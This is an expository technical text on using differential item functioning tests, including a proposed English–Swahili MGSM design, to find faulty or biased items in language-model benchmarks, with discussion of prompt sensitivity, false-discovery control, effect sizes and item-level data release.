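PrismEval estimates the main effect of each prompt variable, such as the order of the options, and uses random item effects to capture how particular combinations of variables affect particular items. It does this instead of estimating item difficulties separately for each of the 6,005 configurations. Treating the item effects as draws from a common distribution lets the method estimate many of them from limited data. In the dissertation's simulations, the method recovered the true parameters accurately when there were enough configurations.

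Random effects normally average zero, which would fix the scale differently from the lasso. In the earlier example with four gaps of 0.5 logits and one of 1.7, an average of zero would attribute 0.74 logits to ability instead of 0.5. The four sound items would then look 0.24 logits too easy, and the fifth 0.96 too hard. In a long benchmark with few affected items, the two assumptions give almost the same result.

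PrismEval's results suggest that few items show DIF across prompts. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some language models were systematically more sensitive than others, but only a small set of tasks had unusual shifts in difficulty. The dissertation attributes these shifts to ambiguity in the tasks, which is plausible because a small change in wording can change how a model interprets an ambiguous question. If this explanation is right, testing for DIF across prompts could help find poorly written questions.

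Testing for differential item functioning (DIF) across prompts wouldn't find every faulty item. Habba and colleagues identified some items that were hard under every prompt variation. A question with the wrong answer in the key may behave this way, and it would show no DIF because the prompt makes no difference to it.

### Five models are too few for a joint test

The decorrelated score test could handle prompt variables similarly, by giving each variable its own entries in the characteristics $\mathbf x$. Ten separators, six labeling schemes and twelve wordings make 720 configurations. Coding the three variables separately would take 25 indicators, compared with 719 for coding each configuration against a reference. The analyst would still have to add products of these indicators for any combinations that might matter.

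The small number of language models is a bigger problem. An analyst who wants conclusions about language models in general has to add up the scores within each model. With five models, the robust version of $T$ can't exceed 5, which is below the threshold of 5.99 for even a single characteristic, so the test can't flag any item, however large its DIF or however many prompts the analyst tries.

Alternatively, the analyst can limit the conclusion to those five language models and treat the prompts as the sample. Thousands of prompts can then provide strong evidence that an item behaves differently under one labeling scheme. But many of the prompts differ in just one feature, so they aren't independent either.

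### When a prompt is noise and when it is a condition

Wang, Jiang and colleagues asked whether one AI system under different prompts should count as one person taking a test repeatedly or as a population of test takers. They suggested that small differences in the results would point to one person and large differences to a population. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose a rule that doesn't depend on the results. Under their rule, a prompt setting is a separate condition if the published score names it, as in "two-shot accuracy". If the score doesn't name the setting and its versions are interchangeable, as with small changes in wording, the analyst should average over them.

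Li and Ni found that adding worked examples to a prompt can reverse which of two models from different families scores higher. On ARC-Easy, a science test, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen2-1.5B without worked examples, but Qwen2-1.5B scored 16.6 points higher with two. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging the two settings would have hidden 15 of them by producing a single winner. On ARC, the drop in Llama-3.2-3B's score disappeared when the worked examples appeared as earlier turns of a conversation instead of as part of the question.

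An apparent difference between model families can therefore depend on the prompt format. If the format affects only some items, those items will appear to have family DIF. Zheng and Yang's data come from a single collection of responses, so this may explain some of the family effects they found.

The character that separates answer options or examples can affect a model's score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that no separator was consistently best for a given language model across benchmarks. If separators changed only the model's ability, the same one should be best on every benchmark, apart from chance. The inconsistency suggests that the effect also depends on the items. It may also depend on how the evaluator reads the replies. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) question whether prompt sensitivity is a weakness of the models or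 largely a product of the evaluation process. The MGSM script that misread French numbers shows how the evaluation process alone can produce such sensitivity.

In a DIF analysis of languages or model families, variation from wording is noise that the analyst can reduce by averaging over several prompts. Li and Ni tested models under 16 combinations of instruction wording and option order. They measured the reliability of item difficulty, which is the share of the variation between items that would reappear under another combination. With one combination, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, using four combinations would raise 0.65 to 0.88, and using all 16 would raise it to 0.97.

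## A design for testing benchmark items, and how to read a flagged item

This proposed design applies the decorrelated score test to language models. It uses a benchmark like MGSM, with 250 maths problems in English and Swahili, and 300 models, five from each of 60 lineages.

### From answers to test statistics

English is the reference group and Swahili the focal group. Every language model answers every item in both languages. The scored answers form a response matrix with 600 rows and 250 columns. Each row also has a label for the model's lineage. Before looking at any results, the analyst picks 40 lineages at random for the main analysis and sets the other 20 aside to check its findings.

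The analyst should also read a sample of the raw replies in both languages to check for scoring errors. If every language model solves an item in both languages, the answers contain no information about DIF, and the analyst should list the item as untested rather than clean. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dropped 8% of their items for a similar reason. They also chose their 114 language models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more, which is a simple way to catch near-copies with unrelated names.

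The analysis then has four steps:

1. Fit a 2PL model without DIF. Each item has the same intercept and slope in both languages, but ability in Swahili has its own mean and spread. This takes 502 parameters.
2. Check how well this model fits.
3. Add an intercept shift and a slope shift for every item, which brings the total to 1,002 parameters, and fit the model with a lasso penalty on the shifts.
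4. Compute the joint statistic $T$ for each item's two shifts, with a variance based on lineage totals.

The check in step 2 is easiest to interpret within one language, because misfit among the English answers can't come from a difference between languages. Meyer, Griston and colleagues (2026) followed the same order in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, with a 20-question test that 777 students took. Before testing for DIF, they checked that a single ability was enough to explain the answers and looked for pairs of questions with leftover correlations above 0.2 in absolute value. They found two such pairs, including two questions about tensor products that they judged different enough to keep.

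Step 3 is the weakest part of the design. The main analysis has 400 respondents for 1,002 parameters, far fewer per parameter than in the simulation by Wang, Liu and Harring. Because slopes (discriminations) on MGSM barely correlate between languages, the analyst should also run a second version that leaves the slopes free, fixes only their average ratio, and tests only the intercepts. Repeating steps 3 and 4 with half and double the chosen penalties would also be useful, because $\lambda'$ helps determine which items act as anchors. A flag that disappears under a slightly different penalty deserves little trust.

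### How many flags would be false

Suppose 200 of the 250 items are fair and 50 have DIF. Testing each item at the 5% level would flag about 10 of the fair ones. If the test also flagged 30 of the 50 items with DIF, a quarter of the 40 flags would be false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule limits this share. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$, and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

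$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate. The rule flags the $k$ items with the smallest p-values. For 250 items and $q=5\%$, the limit is 0.0002 at rank 1 and rises by 0.0002 with every rank. The results might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 29 | 0.00585 | 0.0058 | No |
| 30 | 0.00590 | 0.0060 | Yes |
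| 31 | 0.00900 | 0.0062 | No |

If every later p-value is also above its limit, the rule flags 30 items, including the item at rank 29, even though its p-value is slightly above its own limit. If all 250 items were fair, a cutoff of 0.006 would produce only $250\times0.006=1.5$ false flags on average, which is 5% of 30. Only 200 items are fair in this example, so the expected share of false flags is 4%, or about one of the 30.

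The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Here the same language models answer every item, and an error in the common scale affects all the items, so neither condition is certain. A stricter version of the rule allows any kind of dependence, but for 250 items it divides every limit by about 6.1, so it would miss more real DIF. Before switching to it, the analyst could use simulations to check whether the ordinary rule keeps false flags near the target.

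The p-values need checking, because the chi-square distribution is inaccurate in the far tail when there are only 40 lineages. By the chi-square formula, $T$ must reach 17.0 for a p-value of 0.0002, the threshold after correcting for 250 tests. If the lineages are equally large and their score totals are normally distributed, the correct value is only 14.5, so the formula makes the test too cautious. The problem would be worse with 20 lineages, because $T$ can't exceed 20, so it makes sense to give the main analysis more than half of the lineages.

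### Estimating the size and checking it on new lineages

The one-step estimator gives each flagged item an estimated shift and a confidence interval, again using a variance based on lineage totals. If an item has a 50% success rate, and the correlation between paired answers and the correlation within lineages are both 0.5, the standard error for its difficulty shift is about 0.25 logits with 40 lineages and 0.35 with 20.

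These estimates are too large on average for flagged items, because an item is more likely to pass the cutoff when chance exaggerates its DIF. If the true shift is 0.5 logits, the standard error is 0.25 and the cutoff is a p-value of 0.006, the average estimate among flagged items is about 0.83 logits. The one-step estimator can't remove this bias.

One reason to set aside 20 lineages is to have new data for estimating the shift in each flagged item. The analyst doesn't need to repeat the penalized fit on them. Instead, the analyst can use the 220 or so unflagged items as anchors to estimate each language model's ability in each language, then estimate the shift in each flagged item with a small logistic regression. If the unflagged items still contain some DIF in one direction, the scale will be slightly off.

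An item is confirmed if its shift has the same direction as before and passes a one-sided test at the 5% level. A real shift of 1.32 logits, as in item B, would pass about 98% of the time, but one of 0.64 logits would pass only about 58%, so an unconfirmed item may still have DIF.

### Calibrating the test with simulated and planted DIF

No theorem covers this procedure, so the analyst should test it on data where it is known which items have DIF. The simplest way is to simulate new answers from the no-DIF model in step 1, keeping its item parameters and the estimated abilities in both languages, and run the entire procedure on them. At the 5% level, the procedure should flag about 12 or 13 of the 250 items on average. An average of 20 would mean the p-values are too small.

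With 200 simulated datasets, the analyst gets 50,000 test statistics for items without DIF. If the statistics behave similarly across items, pooling them gives a usable estimate of the cutoff even for a significance level of 0.0002. The simulated language models must also resemble each other within lineages as much as the real ones do, or the simulated data will be easier for the test than the real data. The analyst can add a random effect on each item that models in the same lineage share, and set its size from the real models' residual correlations.

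Health researchers already set DIF cutoffs this way. *Interview Administration of PROMIS Depression and Anxiety Short Forms* simulated 500 datasets without DIF and took its cutoff from the most extreme 1% of the results. In the *Proceedings of the 4th Annual PROMIS® Health Organization Conference*, Schalet, Kaat and colleagues (2018) used 1,000 simulated datasets to set thresholds for comparing English, German and Dutch answers to 19 questions about physical function.

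Shuffling the English and Swahili labels removes any DIF, but it also removes the real difference in ability, because each shuffled group contains a mixture of English and Swahili answers. Without that difference, a wrong response curve no longer produces false DIF, so the false shift of 0.8 logits in the earlier example would shrink to about zero. The test would look well calibrated on the shuffled data but flag the item in the real data.

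Data simulated from the 2PL model keep the ability difference but have the right response curve by construction, so they can't expose this error either. The analyst can instead generate answers from a richer model, for example one with many-step problems, and still analyze them with the 2PL. The analyst can also run a placebo test on real answers by comparing larger and smaller language models in English only, choosing the groups so that their abilities differ by about as much as the English and Swahili abilities do. No translation is involved, so many flags would point to a wrong response curve or to real differences between large and small models.

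To see what the test can detect, the analyst could add known DIF to the simulated data by making 25 Swahili items 0.64 logits harder, then repeat this with 75 and 125 items. Shifting all of them in the same direction is the hardest case for the sparsity assumption. The results would show how common DIF can be before the test starts flagging unshifted items as too easy.

The analyst can also copy ten good Swahili items, add faults to the copies, and have all 300 language models answer them. Thellmann and colleagues describe several faults worth imitating. In a Danish version of a GSM8K problem, a distance of 2 miles became 3 km. In a Danish law question, a 200-acre tract later became 200 hectares, about 2.5 times as large. In a Slovenian question on moral scenarios, "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became the same answer option. These faults wouldn't all shift difficulty by the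 same number of logits, so they test the method more realistically than simulated shifts do. The repaired version of MGSM that Peter and colleagues released allows a similar check, since a flag caused by a bad translation should disappear when language models answer the repaired text.

### How large a difference matters

With 2,500 independent language models in each of two groups, a shift as small as 0.2 logits on an item of medium difficulty would have a p-value of about 0.0004. Conversely, Meyer and colleagues found three questions with moderate estimated DIF between racial groups, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Two of the three favored the focal group.

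This is why the three ETS classes depend on both size and significance. They use the delta scale, which multiplies the difference in log-odds by −2.35. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the class limits as 1 and 1.5 on this scale, or 0.43 and 0.64 logits.

| Class | Size in logits | Condition on significance | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 0.43 | Or any size, if not significantly different from zero | Above 39%, if below 0.43 |
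| B, intermediate | At least 0.43 | Significantly different from zero, but not in class C | 39% or less |
| C, large | At least 0.64 | Significantly greater than 0.43 | 35% or less |

These limits refer to the difference in log-odds at equal ability. In the 2PL model, this difference equals the item's discrimination times its difficulty shift, so an item with a discrimination of 2 reaches 0.64 with a difficulty shift of 0.32 logits.

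Class C is hard to reach with few respondents. *DIF*, a help page for the Rasch software Winsteps, approximates the significance condition as an estimate above 0.43 logits plus two standard errors. With a standard error of 0.25, the estimate must exceed 0.93 logits, so an item with a true shift of 0.64 would enter class C only about 12% of the time. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. For a benchmark, it is best to read the class together with the confidence interval, to avoid mistaking an imprecise estimate for a negligible one.

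The same shift in logits also changes the success rate by different amounts on easy and hard items, as *An Analytic Comparison of Effect Sizes for Differential Item Functioning* points out. A shift of 0.64 lowers a 50% success rate by about 15 percentage points but a 95% success rate by only 4. *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures* (Wyman and Zhang, 2026) compares 15 measures by simulation and recommends reporting three, which for the 2PL model are the Mantel–Haenszel delta, a pseudo R-squared, and the average difference in success rates between matched respondents. The last is probably the most useful for benchmark users, who think in percentage points. It can hide non-uniform DIF that changes direction, so the analyst should also plot the item's curve in each language.

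### DIF in what the test is meant to measure

A large, confirmed difference still doesn't prove that an item is unfair. Maeda and Lu studied 42,180 English and mathematics questions written for American state tests in grades 3 to 11. They trained a language model to predict a question's DIF from its text, then used SHAP, which attributes a prediction to parts of the input, to find the words that drove the predictions. They did this for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys or Hispanic and White students.

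Many of the words were terms from the subject being tested. "Summarize", "narrator" and "evidence" were associated with questions that favored girls, and "growth", "decay" and "rounded" with questions that favored boys. "Equation" and "multiplication" were associated with questions that favored Hispanic over White students. Maeda and Lu suggest that many such words mark small parts of the planned content rather than flaws. For example, girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Those boys must then do better on the other questions, but only the writing questions get flagged because there are fewer of them.

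The evidence is correlational, and the predictions were moderately accurate at best. They explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and White students, the comparison with the least data. Some of the words, such as "a" and "two", looked like noise. The questions had also been written under fairness guidelines, so obvious bias was probably rare. A machine-translated benchmark has no such safeguard, so a larger share of its flagged items may have real faults.

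The same could happen in the Swahili design if language models are worse at the Swahili vocabulary for fractions than at the rest of the language. Problems with fractions would then show DIF even if every translation were perfect. Fractions belong in a test of school maths in Swahili, but someone comparing pure reasoning across languages would rather keep unfamiliar vocabulary out.

A statistical test can't settle this, and *A different view on DIF* (2010) says the decision requires consulting content experts. For the Swahili design, the experts would be bilingual maths teachers. They should review the 30 flagged items mixed with 30 unflagged items of similar difficulty, without knowing which are which. If they find faults in 18 flagged items and 3 unflagged ones, the flags are informative. If the numbers are about equal, the test is picking up something other than visible faults.

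### Items that are wrong in every language

Comparing languages, like comparing prompts, can miss an item with a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel look for such items by fitting each item's response curve twice. They use the four-parameter model

$$P=c_j+(d_j-c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

where $d_j$ is the success rate that extremely able respondents approach. In one fit they set $d_j=1$, so success rises with ability, and in the other $d_j=0$, so success falls with ability. Their indicator is the difference in average log-likelihood:

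$$\Delta\ell_j=\ell_j(d_j=0)-\ell_j(d_j=1)$$

If it is positive, the stronger language models increasingly reject the answer in the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

Land and Bikel applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Leaving aside ambiguous items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabeled. The indicator was positive for 874 items, of which 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. GPT-5.4 judged the items by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so its verdicts aren't fully independent of the answers used to compute the indicator. However, removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 language models barely changed the ranking.

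This method needs far fewer language models than a DIF test. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. A wrong key can reverse an item's curve, which is easier to detect than a modest shift. But a hard question can produce the same pattern if strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer while weak models guess. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high value as a reason to review the item, not to change its label.

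In the Swahili design, the analyst could compute the indicator separately in each language and compare the results:

| Success in English | Success in Swahili | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with ability | Falls with ability | Wrong key, or a fault in the original question |
| Rises with ability | Falls with ability | The translation changed the question |
| Falls with ability | Rises with ability | The translator corrected a fault in the original |
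| Rises with ability | Rises, but with a different curve | Clumsy wording, vocabulary, training data or scoring |

The girl scouts problem would probably be in the second row.

A wrong key can also cause DIF if some language models have memorized it. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, which scores replies during training, matched 78% of the suspected wrong labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. They consider this consistent with contamination, but can't rule out that the model's developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. If language models memorized a wrong answer in English but solved the problem correctly in Swahili, they would be marked right in English and wrong in Swahili. The Swahili text would then look faulty, even though the error is in the key.

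### Repair, remove, report separately or keep

Repairing an item is the best choice when reviewers find a definite fault in the translation, the answer key or the scoring script. All the language models should then answer the repaired item, and the published results should state which version they used. When most strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, checked that the new version kept the relevant facts, and tested whether language models could now solve it. If new translations kept failing because the original was ambiguous, they reworded the English too. They changed 22 of the 250 English questions.

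This procedure finds faults only where language models fail, so the repairs tend to raise scores. It misses translations that make a problem easier. It also missed the wrong weekday in the German version, which Peter and colleagues found only by reading the text. A DIF test flags items that are too easy as well as those that are too hard, and the analyst should repair both.

Removing an item makes sense if it has no defensible answer or cannot be repaired, but removing items just because a test flagged them is risky. Suppose language models solve 95% of the items in English and 80% in Swahili, and the analyst removes 30 items that they solve 95% of the time in English but only 40% in Swahili. The Swahili score rises to 85.5% and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9.5, even if nothing was wrong with those items. Removal can also reverse the order of nearly tied models, so a leaderboard should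 publish the ranking with and without the removed items.

A separate score suits items that are sound but measure something distinct, such as fractions or cultural knowledge. Two scores are more informative here than a single average, whose meaning depends on how many items of each kind the benchmark contains.

The remaining flagged items can stay if reviewers find no fault in them. The analyst should still check how much they affect scores, as researchers do for health questionnaires. *Psychometric properties and reference values of nine PROMIS parent-proxy measures for children* re-estimates scores without the flagged questions and reports how many respondents' scores change noticeably.

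### The data an analyst needs

The DIF test needs only the response matrix, the language of each row and the lineage of each model. Interpreting a flag also requires the item's text and version, the exact prompt, the raw reply, the extracted answer, the score and the sampling settings. Without the raw replies, for example, nobody can tell a mistranslation from a scoring script that misreads numbers. Most published benchmark results contain only totals, so readers can't recover any of this information from them.

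*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing item-level data should become the norm. It introduces OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 language models to over 160,000 items. The archive records the model's settings and stores the original item separately from the input the model received, so users can tell a change in the item from a change in the prompt.

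One of its analyses used task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises. The task asks which animal a given character is afraid of. The 1,000 items fell into three clusters that closely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a language model tends to name, not just on its ability to reason, and totals can obscure this.

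Publishing items risks putting them in training data. The position paper argues that access controls, unpublished test sets and delayed release can reduce this risk, and that open records make contamination easier to detect. If release is delayed, though, a fault found a year later has already affected a year of comparisons. A developer could release the matrix of right and wrong answers immediately, with item numbers instead of text, and give the text only to approved reviewers. Outsiders could then run the DIF test without seeing the questions.

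The other objection is that releasing responses takes extra work. Evaluations have already produced the responses, so no new runs are needed, but someone still has to convert, check and store them. The Swahili design would take more coordination because it needs combined data from many groups. OpenEval has between 11 and 252 language models per dataset, so even its best-covered dataset falls short of 300.
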